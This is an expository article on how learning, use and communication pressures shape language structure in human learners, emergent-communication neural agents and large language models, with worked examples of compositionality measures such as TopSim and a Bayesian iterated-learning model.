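# How communicative success, production effort and learnability shape language in people, large language models and communicating agents

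## What does it mean for learning and use to shape a language?

A language survives only while people keep learning and using it. Children learn it from the speech of the people around them, and others later learn from what they say. Each learner extends some patterns, loses others and passes on a slightly different version. After six centuries of such changes, modern readers need footnotes to understand Chaucer's English. In *How Culture and Biology Interact to Shape Language and the Language Faculty*, Kenny Smith (2018) concludes that forms that are easy to learn, easy to produce or useful for communication should spread and replace forms that are harder to learn, take more effort or are less useful.

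Linguists have long accepted that this cycle changes words and grammar over the centuries. A bolder claim is that it also produced the features all human languages share, above all the ability to build new sentences from familiar parts. Steven Pinker and Paul Bloom argued in 1990 that such features come from biological evolution, which gave the human mind predispositions for language. Smith (2022), in *How language learning and language use create linguistic structure*, accepts that biology must play some role, since no other species has anything like language, but first asks how much comes "for free" from learning and use. Both can be observed today, and an explanation based on them needs no extra evolutionary step that would be hard to document.

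### Three pressures

A pressure is anything about learning or using a language that makes some forms more likely to survive than others. The three that recur throughout this field are communicative success, production effort and learnability.

Communicative success is how often, or how exactly, a receiver recovers what the sender meant. English once had a word *quean*, for a prostitute or promiscuous woman, which most speakers would pronounce just like *queen*, so a listener could confuse the two. The word has almost disappeared. *The natural selection of words* includes this example from the linguist Dwight Bolinger, who attributed the loss to the clash between similar forms and dissimilar meanings. One word is weak evidence, however, and changing manners may have contributed as much to its decline.

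Production effort is the effort a sender puts into a message, usually measured by length, time or number of symbols. For example, *bus* takes less effort to say than *omnibus*, the longer form that Londoners used in 1830.

Learnability is how quickly and accurately a new learner acquires a language from limited examples. *English verb regularization in books and tweets* tracks the history of many past tenses, including *burned*, which has gained ground on *burnt* over the past two hundred years. A learner who has never met *burnt* can still form *burned* by adding *-ed*. The pressure to follow the rule varies between verbs, though. *Internal and External Dynamics in Language* finds that irregular forms made up a steady 65 to 70 per cent of all past tenses in running text in a corpus covering 160 years of American English, because the most common verbs have stayed irregular. Learners hear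 *went* so often that they can learn it without a rule.

These pressures conflict. A speaker who cared only about effort would use one short word for everything. That language would be easy to learn but useless to listeners.

### Holistic, compositional and degenerate languages

Researchers sort the miniature languages in their experiments by how words relate to meanings. For example, three different vocabularies could name the same four pictures, each combining a shape (bean or star) with a pattern (checked or spotted).

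| Picture | Degenerate | Holistic | Compositional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked bean | poi | kimei | egewawa |
| Spotted bean | poi | pobo | egewuwu |
| Checked star | poi | tuhani | megawawa |
| Spotted star | poi | wige | megawuwu |

In a degenerate language, many meanings share the same message; here, a single word covers every meaning. In a holistic language, each meaning has its own unrelated message, so a learner who knows three of the words cannot infer the fourth. In a compositional language, parts of a message stand for parts of its meaning. Here, *ege-* means the bean, *mega-* the star, *-wawa* checked and *-wuwu* spotted. The compositional words come from an experiment with human learners that Smith (2022) reviews, and the other two columns are for contrast.

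Building words from reusable parts reduces how much learners must memorize, and this reduction grows with the number of meanings. *The Cultural Evolution of Structured Languages in an Open‐Ended, Continuous World* gives the example of triangles that vary in size (three values), width (two) and position (four). A learner who knows nine syllables, one for each value, can form 3 × 2 × 4 = 24 distinct words. In a holistic language, the learner would have to memorize all 24 words separately. Natural languages mix the holistic and compositional principles. *Dog* and *log* differ by one letter but have unrelated meanings. Anyone who knows both words can still understand new sentences that contain them.

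Compositional languages are also rare among the possible ones, so their appearance needs an explanation. *Linguistic structure is an evolutionary trade-off between simplicity and expressivity* (Smith, Tamariz and Kirby, 2013) considers four meanings, each with two features, and four two-letter words. There are 4⁴ = 256 ways to assign a word to every meaning. In 24 of them each meaning gets a word of its own, and only four of those are compositional, with the first letter expressing the first feature and the second letter the second. A language picked at random from the 256 would therefore be compositional about 1.6% of the time.

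### Two experiments

Old texts and surveys of living languages record the results of learning and use, from which linguists can only infer the process. Researchers can watch this process in new sign languages, which arise when deaf people come together without a common language, but they cannot control it. Experimenters have therefore built small versions of the process in which they can change one thing at a time.

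The philosopher David Lewis introduced the signalling game in 1969. It has two players, and the first knows something that the second needs to find out. *Language Evolution with Deep Learning* (Rita, Michel and colleagues, 2024) describes how a round works. The sender observes a target, say a blue circle, and composes a message from a fixed stock of initially meaningless symbols. The receiver, who doesn't know what the sender saw, acts on the message. In the discrimination version, the receiver picks the target from a set that also contains other objects, called distractors. In the reconstruction version, the receiver works out the target's features (shape, colour, style) from the message alone. Both players then get a reward that depends on the outcome, adjust their behaviour and play again.

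The experimenter decides how many different messages the players can send. With *k* symbols and messages exactly *n* symbols long, there are *kⁿ* possible messages, so three symbols and a length of three give 27. Rita and colleagues point out that a larger vocabulary and longer messages let the sender convey more, while a tight limit forces the players to compress information and so favours a more structured code.

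People can play the same game. *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure* (Kirby, 2017) describes a version in which two participants at networked computers take turns as "director" and "matcher". The director sends a label, and the matcher uses it to pick a scene from an array.

An iterated learning chain passes a language from one generation to the next, with each learner studying the previous learner's output. Kirby, Cornish and Smith (2008), in *Cumulative cultural evolution in the laboratory*, started each chain with 27 pictures, which combined three shapes, three colours and three kinds of motion, and gave each picture a random label of two to four syllables. They trained the first participant on 14 randomly chosen pairs. The participant went through these pairs six times, with practice tests along the way, seeing each label alone for one second and then with its picture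 for five more. In the final test, the participant typed labels for all 27 pictures, including the 13 that had never appeared with a label in training. These answers, with any mistakes left in, became the language for the next participant, after a new random split. The first experiment had four chains of ten participants each. All the participants thought they were reproducing an "alien" language as faithfully as they could, and none guessed that it came from another participant.

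Holding back 13 pairs creates a transmission bottleneck, a limit on how much of a language each new learner sees. Learners can pass on a language intact if it has some regularity, but not if it is holistic, because then the 14 labels they see in training do not help them work out the other 13.

The two designs isolate different pressures. In the plain chain, labels have to be learnable, but participants never have to make another person understand them. In the plain game, the players have to understand each other, but the same two play throughout, so no newcomer has to learn their code. Experimenters can combine the designs by having a pair learn a language, play the game with it and pass the result to a new pair. *Models of symbol emergence in communication* (2023) describes a cruder equivalent for neural networks, in which the experimenter periodically wipes what some of the networks have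 learned so that they have to learn the code again. Neither the chain nor the game explicitly penalizes production effort, so researchers have to add that pressure separately.

### What the situation demands and what the learner brings

A pressure is a property of the situation, whereas an inductive bias is a learner's tendency to prefer some languages over others that fit the same data equally well. A drawing experiment by Monica Tamariz and Simon Kirby, which Kirby recounts in his 2017 article, illustrates both. Participants copied an abstract drawing in chains, with each person copying the previous person's result. In one set of chains, participants could see the drawing while they copied it. In the other, it was taken away as soon as they began to draw. Drawings grew steadily simpler in the second set and stayed as complex as before in the first. Participants in both sets presumably shared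 the same preference for simple shapes, but it changed the drawings only when they had to rely on memory.

The mathematics of Bayesian learning keeps the two apart explicitly. Write *h* for a candidate grammar and *d* for the utterances a learner has heard. Then

P(*h* | *d*) ∝ P(*d* | *h*) × P(*h*)

The left side is the probability of the grammar after the learner has heard the data. The first factor on the right is how well the grammar predicts the data. The second, P(*h*), is the prior, or inductive bias, which is how much the learner favoured that grammar before hearing anything. The situation determines the amount of data in *d*, which is the width of the bottleneck.

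In 2007, Kirby, Mike Dowman and Tom Griffiths used this formula to simulate chains of learners who slightly preferred regular word forms to irregular ones and always chose the most probable grammar. The learners needed some preference for regularity, but its strength did not affect which languages the chains eventually produced. The fewer examples each learner heard, the more regular the languages became, far more so than the preference alone would suggest. So a strong regularity in the world's languages need not reflect a strong bias in the human mind. However, this result depends on learners always choosing the most probable grammar. If they instead choose each grammar in proportion to its probability, the distribution of languages comes to match the prior.

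Each learner sees only a limited sample of a language, and this bottleneck puts pressure on languages to be learnable. Which languages get through depends on the learners' inductive biases.

### Three kinds of learner

The human participants in these experiments are mostly adults. The 80 people whom Kirby and colleagues recruited in 2008, for example, were university students with an average age of 22.5. Adults come with limited memories, habits of attention and at least one complete language. Kirby asks whether their artificial languages become compositional only because they already speak a compositional language. To address this, his group simulated learners that had only a general preference for simple descriptions, and the results closely matched those from human participants.

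Communicating agents are neural networks that develop a code by playing a game together, without training on any human language. A neural network turns an input into an output through layers of arithmetic, and the numbers it multiplies by, called weights, determine what it does. The weights start at random values, so the sender's first messages are meaningless and the receiver can only guess. Suppose the sender is given a blue circle and emits the symbols 7 2 2, and the receiver happens to choose the blue circle. The networks are rewarded, and the training procedure adjusts both networks' weights so that the sender becomes slightly more likely to use 7 2 2 for blue circles and the receiver slightly more likely to choose a blue circle in response. Over many rounds, these chance successes turn into a code, which is implicit in the sender's weights rather than written down as a list of words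 or rules.

Messages made of separate symbols make training harder, because networks normally learn by tracing an error backwards through smooth arithmetic, and choosing a symbol is not a smooth operation. *A Review of the Applications of Deep Learning-Based Emergent Communication* (2024) describes the two usual solutions. REINFORCE raises the probability of choices that earned a reward. Gumbel-Softmax replaces the choice with a smooth approximation, so that the correction can pass from receiver to sender. The networks can be very simple. The system in *Searching for the Most Human-like Emergent Language* (2025) combines a single-hidden-layer network with a small recurrent network that writes or reads a message one symbol at a time.

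Large language models also begin with random weights, but they learn from human language first. In pre-training, the network adjusts its weights to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across an enormous body of text. Developers then train it further on examples of instructions with good responses. They have people compare several responses, train a second network to predict those people's preferences, and train the model to produce responses that the second network scores highly. Developers also reward models for correct answers that a program can check, such as the solution to a mathematics problem or code that passes its tests.

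When researchers teach a trained model an artificial language, they usually leave its weights unchanged and rely on in-context learning, in which the model picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt. In *Shaping Shared Languages* (2025), the prompt described the model as a language learner and listed invented words with the features they stood for. The experimenters updated this vocabulary as the model produced new labels. Once the communication game began, they also marked each item with a 1 or a 0 to show whether the last exchange about it had succeeded. The model's only information about the new language is in that prompt, which it processes with weights shaped by human text.

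In *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks* (2024; journal version 2025), Lukas Galke and Limor Raviv proposed comparing people, communicating agents and language models by the pressures that act on each. They separated the pressures a learner meets by default from those an experimenter has to add. Their reason was that a language model may resemble people simply because it was trained on human data. Communicating agents start without such data, so a human-like feature in their code must come from the game, the networks or something the experimenter put in.

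## How are success, effort and learnability measured?

A small example can illustrate every measure in common use. Suppose people need names for four objects. A red circle comes up half the time, a red square a quarter of the time, and a blue circle and a blue square an eighth of the time each. Here are four possible codes, written with the letters *a* and *b*.

| Object | Frequency | Code 1 | Code 2 | Code 3 | Code 4 |
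|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle | 1/2 | aa | aa | a | a |
| Red square | 1/4 | ab | bb | ba | a |
| Blue circle | 1/8 | ba | ab | bba | a |
| Blue square | 1/8 | bb | ba | bbb | a |

Code 1 is compositional, with the first letter of each word standing for colour and the second for shape. Code 4 is degenerate. Codes 2 and 3 give every object its own word, with no obvious pattern.

### Communicative success

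In a discrimination game, success is the share of rounds in which the receiver picks the target. A receiver guessing at random among the target and *K* distractors is right 1/(*K* + 1) of the time, which is 25% with the three distractors in *Shaping Shared Languages*. *Deep Learning Agents and the Emergence of Compositional Languages* (Bailey, Child and Weyde, 2026) reports experiments with anywhere from no distractors to thousands, so an accuracy of 60% means little without the number of candidates. With no distractors, the receiver judges whether the object it sees is the one the sender described.

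Blind guessing can also be too low a baseline. A receiver who hears only Code 4 learns nothing from the messages but can always pick the most common object on offer. This strategy is right half the time when all four objects are candidates, twice the rate of blind guessing, and 71% of the time when the target appears with one randomly chosen distractor.

High accuracy does not guarantee an unambiguous code either. Talebirad, Redman and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Structure*, had two copies of a language model play 200 rounds with eight objects, four of them on display each time. When the models could see only their last 20 rounds, they reached 66% accuracy by the end, against 25% for blind guessing. Yet the collision rate, the share of objects whose usual message is also the usual message for some other object, averaged 75% over three runs. The receiver was using the display to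 fill in what the message left out. For example, a word that means only "red" is enough when just one of the four displayed objects is red.

In a reconstruction game, the receiver has no candidates to choose from and must name every feature. *Information Structure in Mappings* (Conklin, 2025) used meanings such as "Ollie loves Osgood", built from 25 subjects, 25 verbs and 25 objects. These make 15,625 possible meanings, so a random guess has a 1 in 15,625 chance of being exactly right. Scoring each feature separately is more lenient. If a receiver of Code 4 always answers "red circle", the whole answer is right 50% of the time, but the colour is right 75% of the time and the shape 62.5%, an average of about 69%.

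### Production effort

The usual measure of effort is mean message length, weighted by how often each message is needed:

*L* = Σ *p*(*m*) × length(*m*)

Here *p*(*m*) is the frequency of meaning *m*, and the sum runs over all meanings. Codes 1 and 2 have a mean length of 2 letters, and Code 4 has a mean length of 1. For Code 3 the sum is ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 3 + ⅛ × 3 = 1.75 letters. Code 3 takes less effort than Code 1 only because its shortest word names the most common object. Without weighting by frequency, its words average 2.25 letters.

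A shorter code with the words *a*, *b*, *aa* and *ab* would average 1.25 letters, but it would work only if the sender paused between messages. Without pauses, *aa* could mean one blue circle or two red ones. No word in Code 3 is the beginning of another, so a receiver can divide an unbroken string of letters correctly.

With people, experimenters can replace length(*m*), the number of letters, with the number of seconds it takes to say or type the message. The two measures can rank messages differently. *WWW* has three letters and *World Wide Web* has twelve, but *WWW* takes longer to say because it has nine syllables instead of three. For language models, the natural unit is the token, the piece of text that a model reads or writes in one step. A common word such as *language* is usually one token, while an invented label of the same length, such as *giniwite* from *Shaping Shared Languages*,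 takes several.

None of these units measures effort that a neural network expends in the way a speaker does. Galke and Raviv point out that a longer message takes a network no more effort to produce, so length is a proxy for effort carried over from people.

### Learnability

The simplest test of learnability gives learners a fixed amount of exposure and counts how many words they then get right. Because a near miss shows more learning than a wild guess, many researchers also use edit distance, the smallest number of single-letter insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one word into another. In *Deep neural networks and humans both benefit from compositional language structure*, Galke, Ram and Raviv (2024) score each answer as one minus the edit distance divided by word length. A learner who writes *wangsus* for *wangsuus* drops one of eight letters and scores 0.875.

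Researchers can measure learning speed by repeating the test during training. Galke and colleagues tested 1,000 small networks after each of 100 training rounds and recorded the round in which the networks first exceeded the human participants' final score.

In iterated learning chains, researchers compare each person's words with those of the person before. *The Cultural Evolution of Structured Languages in an Open‐Ended, Continuous World* defines the error between generations as

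*E* = (1/*M*) Σ distance(*s*, *s′*) / length of the longer word

where *s* and *s′* are the words that two successive learners use for the same item and *M* is the number of items, 48 triangles in that study. If a learner of Code 1 makes one mistake and calls the blue square *ba*, the error is (0 + 0 + 0 + ½)/4 = 0.125. Perfect scores were out of reach in the triangle study, because triangles vary continuously and successive participants also had to draw the same boundaries between categories.

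Reproduction error can fall for more than one reason. In *Cultural Transmission Promotes the Emergence of Statistical Properties That Support Language Learning*, people reproduced sequences in chains. By generation nine, the error had fallen from 0.43 to 0.28, and the average sequence had shrunk from 12 items to 9.4. Short sequences are easier to reproduce whatever their pattern, so the researchers included length as a separate factor in their statistical model. A degenerate language such as Code 4 is the easiest to reproduce and would pass down a chain with no error.

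For language models, the standard measure is perplexity. A model assigns a probability to everything that might come next. If it gave probability *q* to what actually came, its surprise is −log₂ *q* bits, so one bit for a probability of 1/2 and two bits for 1/4. The average surprise over a text is the cross-entropy *H*, and

perplexity = 2^*H*

which is the number of equally likely options that would leave the model just as uncertain. Take a model that reads a stream of Code 1 messages without seeing the objects. If it starts by treating the four words as equally likely, its surprise is always 2 bits and its perplexity is 4. Once it has learned how common each word is, the average falls to 1.75 bits and the perplexity to about 3.4. Further training cannot lower it, because nobody can predict which object will come up next. Codes 2 and 3 have the same floor. Code 4 has a perplexity of 1, since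 every message is the same.

Perplexity alone mixes up how predictable a language is with how hard it is to learn. *Languages with more speakers tend to be harder to (machine-)learn* (Koplenig and Wolfer, 2023) separates the two by training models on texts in 1,293 languages and plotting the bits needed per symbol against the amount of training text. One number describes the floor that the curve approaches and another describes how fast it gets there. Only the second measures learning difficulty. A follow-up used the same Bible verses in up to 504 languages and measured how much each extra batch of text improved a model's predictions. Large gains from late batches meant that the model was still learning.

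### Learnable for whom?

All these scores depend on who is learning. Suppose a learner has seen the words for three of the objects and has to work out the word for the blue square.

The first learner tries to link each letter position to a feature. In Code 1, blue words start with *b* and square words end with *b*, so this learner answers *bb*, which is correct. In Code 2, the first letter depends on shape, so the answer should start with *b*. The only blue word so far (*ab*) and the only square word so far (*bb*) both end in *b*, so the learner answers *bb*, which is already the word for the red square.

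The second learner notices the first letter and whether the next letter repeats it. In Code 2, red words repeat the letter (*aa*, *bb*) and the blue word does not (*ab*), so this learner correctly answers *ba*. Code 2 therefore has a rule, though it is easy to miss. The same habit fails on Code 1, where it leads to *ba* instead of *bb*. Each learner finds a different code learnable, and we can't determine from the codes alone which learner is typical. Smith and colleagues similarly warn that one of their own four-word languages, which they class as holistic, would count as compositional if the second letter were allowed to express the first feature.

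Real learners also make errors at different rates on the same languages, so a language has no single error rate. In a 2021 study, Limor Raviv and colleagues taught ten artificial languages to adults, and Galke and colleagues later taught the same languages to small neural networks and to OpenAI's language model GPT-3.5. People made errors on 33.3% of the words they had studied, the networks on 13.9% and GPT-3.5 on 7.4%. These figures are not a fair ranking of the learners, because the networks had 100 rounds of training and GPT-3.5 had the vocabulary in its prompt.

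### Topographic similarity

Researchers also want to know whether a code's structure lets a learner work out new words. Their most common measure is topographic similarity (TopSim), the correlation between distances among meanings and distances among messages. Henry Brighton and Simon Kirby described the idea in 2006, and *Emergence of Linguistic Communication from Referential Games with Symbolic and Pixel Input* (2018) applied it to codes invented by neural networks. Bailey and colleagues list 26 studies that use it.

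The calculation starts with every possible pair of meanings. For each pair, the researcher measures how far apart the two meanings are and how far apart their messages are:

TopSim = ρ(distances between meanings, distances between messages)

Spearman's correlation, ρ, replaces each number with its rank before correlating and runs from −1 to 1. For the four codes, the table is based on the number of features that differ in each pair of objects and the edit distance between their words.

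| Pair | Features that differ | Code 1 | Code 2 | Code 3 | Code 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle, red square | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Red circle, blue circle | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Red circle, blue square | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Red square, blue circle | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Red square, blue square | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Blue circle, blue square | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

In Code 1 the two sets of distances match exactly, so TopSim is 1. In Code 2 the most different words belong to objects that share a feature, and TopSim is −0.5. In Code 3 tied distances share an average rank, so the ranks are 2, 4.5, 6, 2, 4.5, 2 for the words and 2.5, 2.5, 5.5, 5.5, 2.5, 2.5 for the objects. Their correlation is 3/√(15 × 12), or about 0.22. TopSim is undefined for Code 4 because its word distances are all zero, and a correlation requires variation.

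Code 2 follows a strict rule but has a negative score, which shows a weakness in the measure. Two ordinary features of human languages cause the same problem. A fully compositional code might use *r* for red, *b* for blue, *c* for circle and *s* for square. Its words *rc*, *rs*, *bc* and *bs* have a TopSim of 1.

- Add a synonym, so that *k* can also mean red, and let the sender call the red square *ks*. Every letter still has a fixed meaning, but *rc* and *ks* now look as different as two words can, and TopSim falls to 0.71.
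- Let the sender put the shape first, as people can do when word order is free, and call the red square *sr*. A receiver who knows the letters still understands it, but TopSim falls to 0.5.

Natural languages do both. In Conklin's Basque example, "Ollie saw Ernest" can be *Ollie Ernest ikusi zuen* or *Ollie ikusi zuen Ernest*. Bailey and colleagues add words with several meanings, such as *bank*, and negation, since a small word like *not* can reverse a sentence's meaning without changing the rest of it.

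The TopSim score also depends on how the researcher defines distance. *Emergence of Numeric Concepts in Multi-Agent Autonomous Communication* (2019) scored the same emergent codes for quantities with two distance measures. The first counted the numbers that differed, so one item was as far from two as from four. The second used how far apart the numbers were and gave a much higher TopSim.

Evidence is mixed on whether a high TopSim score predicts that agents can communicate about new objects. *On the Correspondence between Compositionality and Imitation in Emergent Neural Communication* (2023) cites a correlation of 0.83 between TopSim and accuracy on unseen objects, but Bailey and colleagues describe two studies that found only a poor correlation when the objects were photographs, which have no definitive list of features. *Concept-Best-Matching* (2024) also objects that TopSim gives a single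 number for a whole language and never identifies which symbol stands for which concept. TopSim is most useful with simple objects whose features the experimenter chose. Even there, a high score is better evidence than a low one, because a high score usually means compositional structure and a low score can have many causes.

### Measuring variation directly

In *Compositionality with Variation Reliably Emerges in Neural Networks* (2023), Henry Conklin and Kenny Smith proposed separate measures of synonyms, homonyms and free word order, and applied them to codes that their own newly trained networks developed. The measures use entropy, the uncertainty about an outcome, which is zero when the outcome is always the same and highest when all outcomes are equally likely. Conklin and Smith divide the entropy by its highest possible value, so each score runs from 0, for a perfectly regular language,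 to 1.

Synonymy is the uncertainty about which symbol will appear, given a feature value such as "red". The calculation uses the message position where the symbol is most predictable for each value, then averages over all values. Homonymy is the uncertainty about the feature value, given a symbol in a certain position. Word-order freedom is low when all the values of a feature, such as every colour, appear predictably in the same position.

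Code 1 scores 0 on all three. Code 2 scores 0.5 on all three, because its first letter reliably gives the shape but no single letter gives the colour. These scores describe Code 2 more fairly than its TopSim of −0.5, though they still don't capture the rule about repeated letters. The measures also overlap. The code with *sr* for the red square has free word order and no synonyms, yet it scores 0.25 on both synonymy and word-order freedom, because a letter that moves makes each position less predictable.

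Conklin checked the measures on two artificial languages. A perfectly regular one scored 0 for synonymy and word-order freedom and 0.12 for homonymy, and one with random messages scored 0.99 on all three. The perfectly regular language had a TopSim of only 0.62. It therefore makes more sense to compare a raw TopSim score with that of a perfectly regular language in the same setting than with the theoretical maximum of 1.

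### Generalising to new meanings

Raviv and colleagues devised a generalisation score for their 2021 study, and Galke and colleagues reused it for neural networks. After training, the learner names some new items. These items have no correct names in a holistic language, so the score compares the learner's names for them with the names that learner gives to familiar items. It is the correlation, across all pairs of one familiar and one new item, between the items' difference in meaning and the length-adjusted edit distance between their names. The score is high if similar items get similar names.

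A learner who knows three words of Code 1 and calls the blue square *bb* scores 1. If the learner reuses *ba*, the word for the blue circle, the score is 0. Like TopSim, though, the measure does not capture the hidden rule of Code 2, so a learner who works out that rule and correctly answers *ba* scores −0.5.

### Comparing the four codes

The next table compares the pressures. Success is the rate of exact answers when the receiver knows the code. Learnability is whether the position-based learner above can work out the blue square's word from the other three words.

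| Code | Success | Mean length | Works out the fourth word? | TopSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 2 | yes | 1 |
| 2 | 100% | 2 | no | −0.5 |
| 3 | 100% | 1.75 | no | 0.22 |
| 4 | 50% | 1 | yes | undefined |

No code is best on all three pressures. Code 4 is the shortest and the easiest to learn, but its receiver can only guess. Among the codes that always succeed, Code 3 takes the least effort, and Code 1 is the only one this learner can complete. Code 3 marks blue with *bb* at the start of the word, but it marks shape differently for red and blue objects, so knowing the red words does not help the learner with the blue ones. Making the most common word shorter broke the pattern that made Code 1 easy to extend.

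## Why does compositional structure need both learning and communication?

A language that only had to be easy to learn could end up like Code 4, with one word for everything. But from the late 1990s, several groups simulated chains of learners on computers, starting each chain with random words, and compositional languages kept appearing. The simulated learners ranged from neural networks to programs that searched for grammar rules. Kirby concludes that the simulations had the transmission bottleneck in common. When Kirby and colleagues ran similar chains with people in 2008, the languages became easier to learn but not compositional.

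### Learning without communication

The first participants in the four chains reduced the 27 random words to between 17 and 24, and by the tenth generation only two to five remained. Reproduction error fell by an average of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. Near the end of some chains, participants gave all 27 pictures exactly the same names as the previous participant had, although they had studied only about half.

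Learners can name unseen pictures correctly only if each word covers a recognisable group, so having fewer words does not explain this accuracy. If one word named both a black spiralling triangle and a red bouncing square, nobody could guess the second use from the first, and a learner would have to see both.

Such groups formed gradually. By generation four of one chain, *tuge* meant any picture with horizontal movement, while the other words followed no clear pattern. By generation six, *poi* meant most spiralling pictures, but blue spiralling triangles and squares were *tupin* and red ones were *tupim*. The next participant kept only two of these exceptions. From generation eight, *tuge* meant anything moving horizontally, *poi* meant anything spiralling, and the names for bouncing objects depended on their shape.

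All four chains eventually stopped distinguishing colours. One participant decided that "color is not important to these aliens". Kirby and colleagues connect this to people's known bias towards expecting a word to refer to an object's shape rather than its colour or texture. The participants' biases therefore probably influenced which distinctions survived.

### Filtering out ambiguous words

In a second experiment, Kirby and colleagues filtered the training set. Whenever a word named several pictures in it, they kept one at random and moved the others to the unseen set. This filter stood in for the trouble that ambiguous words cause in conversation. The new participants did the same task as before and did not know about the filter.

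| Chain | Words at start | Generation 1 | Generation 5 | Generation 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered 1 | 27 | 17 | 4 | 2 |
| Unfiltered 2 | 27 | 17 | 6 | 4 |
| Unfiltered 3 | 27 | 24 | 5 | 5 |
| Unfiltered 4 | 27 | 23 | 11 | 4 |
| Filtered 1 | 27 | 23 | 21 | 16 |
| Filtered 2 | 27 | 26 | 16 | 12 |
| Filtered 3 | 27 | 11 | 17 | 12 |
| Filtered 4 | 27 | 19 | 17 | 23 |

The filter prevents the next learner from seeing one word used for many pictures. Nine of the 27 pictures show horizontal movement. If one participant called all nine *tuge*, the next would see at most one of them with that name and would have to find names for the other eight. Parts of words can still be passed on, because different words can share a beginning or ending.

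Error fell in the filtered chains too, by an average of 0.43. Kirby and colleagues measured structure with a correlation much like TopSim and compared it with the scores of 1,000 random reassignments of the same words. Structure rose by an average of 5.6 standard deviations in the unfiltered chains and 6.8 in the filtered ones. The filtered chains developed a different kind of structure. In one of them, every word at generation nine except *renana*, for a bouncing red circle, had three parts, one each for colour, shape and movement.

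If participants had only been copying the grammar of their native language, the unfiltered chains should have become compositional too. The filtered languages were still imperfect, with 12 to 23 words for 27 pictures. The filter removed ambiguous words from the training material, but participants could create new ones in the final test.

In *Learning a non-linguistic code for inferred rules from reward*, Capone (2026) reanalysed these chains by dividing the number of distinct words by the number of meanings. At generation ten, this ratio averaged 0.14 in the unfiltered chains and 0.59 in the filtered ones (the word counts in the 2008 article give 0.58). The difference was 0.45, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.17 to 0.74, which is wide because there were only four chains of each kind. The ratio does not measure structure, so a holistic language with 27 unrelated words for the 27 meanings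 would score 1, the maximum.

Capone made the comparison because neural networks can also lose distinct words. In the game, one network saw examples of a rule for transforming a coloured grid and sent eight symbols to a second network, which had to apply the rule to a new grid. When Capone trained the networks on every kind of rule from the start, using only rewards for success, the sender sent nearly the same message whatever examples it saw. The pair solved 2.3% of new three-step rules. Adding a training term to favour messages that varied with the input raised this to 15.0%.

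Capone warns that the pressures and mechanisms differ between the two cases. The networks were rewarded for being understood, unlike the human participants in 2008. But this reward does not guarantee an expressive code, because once all the messages are alike, the receiver learns to ignore them and the sender gains nothing by varying them.

### Adding a partner

The filter was a substitute for communication, so Kirby, Monica Tamariz, Hannah Cornish and Smith replaced it with real communication in 2015. Their 12 scenes combined three shapes with four textures. Two participants learned the same random words and then took turns describing scenes to each other. The last labels one of them used became the training material for the next pair.

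In these chains, compositional languages developed. One part of each word gave the shape and the other the texture, with the order varying between chains. The researchers also kept some pairs in the laboratory for the whole experiment, so that no new learners ever arrived. Their random words hardly changed. Kirby, in *Simulating Language 6*, a set of lecture slides, summarises the outcomes:

| New learners | Communication | Resulting language |
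|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Compositional |
| Yes | No | Degenerate |
| No | Yes | Holistic |

The pairs who stayed together had little reason to change their language. They started with a different word for each of the 12 scenes, which was enough to understand each other, and they had time to memorise them all.

### A model of the trade-off

The 2015 study also simulated the experiment with Bayesian learners, who had no native language to copy. The meanings had two features with two values each, and the words had two syllables. The prior gave higher probability to languages with shorter descriptions, so degenerate languages were the most probable, followed by compositional and then holistic ones. During conversation, speakers avoided words that would not identify the target. As in the experiment, compositional languages became dominant only when the model included both new learners and communication.

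*Cumulative cultural evolution, population structure and the origin of combinatoriality* (Kirby and Tamariz, 2022) uses a slightly modified version of this model that is simple enough to work through by hand. It has four unrelated meanings and eight possible words: *ac*, *ad*, *bc*, *bd*, *pr*, *ps*, *qr* and *qs*. Since the meanings have no features, the individual letters stand for nothing, like the *c* in *cat*. Kirby and Tamariz call the reuse of such meaningless parts combinatorial structure. It saves memory in the same way as compositional structure.

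There are 8⁴ = 4,096 ways to assign a word to each meaning. In eight of them, one word covers all four meanings. Another 1,680 give every meaning its own word, and only 48 of these reuse letters as much as possible, as *ac ad bc bd* does. The length of a language's description, in bits, is

*L* = −Σ log₂ *p*(letter)

where the sum runs over all eight letters in the four words and *p* is each letter's share of them. In *ac ac ac ac*, each letter makes up half of the total and costs 1 bit, so *L* is 8. In *ac ad bc bd*, each letter makes up a quarter, so *L* is 16. In *ac bd pr qs*, no letter repeats, and *L* is 24. The prior probability of a language is proportional to

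2^−*L*

so before hearing anything, a learner considers *ac ac ac ac* 2⁸ = 256 times as probable as *ac ad bc bd*, and 65,536 times as probable as *ac bd pr qs*.

Learners assume that speakers choose the right word 95% of the time and each of three wrong words 1.67% of the time. Each utterance that fits one language but contradicts another therefore makes the second language 57 times less probable relative to the first.

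Speakers also care about ambiguity. If a word has *a* meanings in some language, speakers multiply its weight in that language by

(1/*a*)^γ

where γ (gamma) sets how much they mind. They add up these weights over all languages, in proportion to how probable they consider each language, and choose the word with the highest total. With γ = 0, ambiguity does not matter. With γ = 100, a word with two meanings loses almost all its weight, because (1/2)¹⁰⁰ is less than 10⁻³⁰.

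Suppose a learner has heard *ac*, *ad* and *bc* once each, for the first three meanings, and now has to name the fourth. The table shows the languages that fit all three words.

| Fourth word | Length of the whole language (bits) | Probability relative to *bd* | Meanings of that word |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ac* | 14.5 | 2.85 | 2 |
| *ad* | 15.2 | 1.69 | 2 |
| *bc* | 15.2 | 1.69 | 2 |
| *bd* | 16 | 1 | 1 |
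| *pr*, *ps*, *qr* or *qs* | 20 | 0.06 each | 1 |

Languages that contradict one of the three words add a little to the totals, but not enough to change which is largest. With γ = 0, the speaker says *ac*, which now has two meanings. The next learner may hear the ambiguous version, and the vocabulary starts to shrink. With γ = 100, the speaker says *bd*, which completes the pattern.

Selecting *bd* requires both the prior and the penalty. The prior alone favours *ac*, while the penalty alone rules out *ac*, *ad* and *bc* but does not distinguish between the remaining five words. Together they favour *bd* over each of the other four by 16 to 1.

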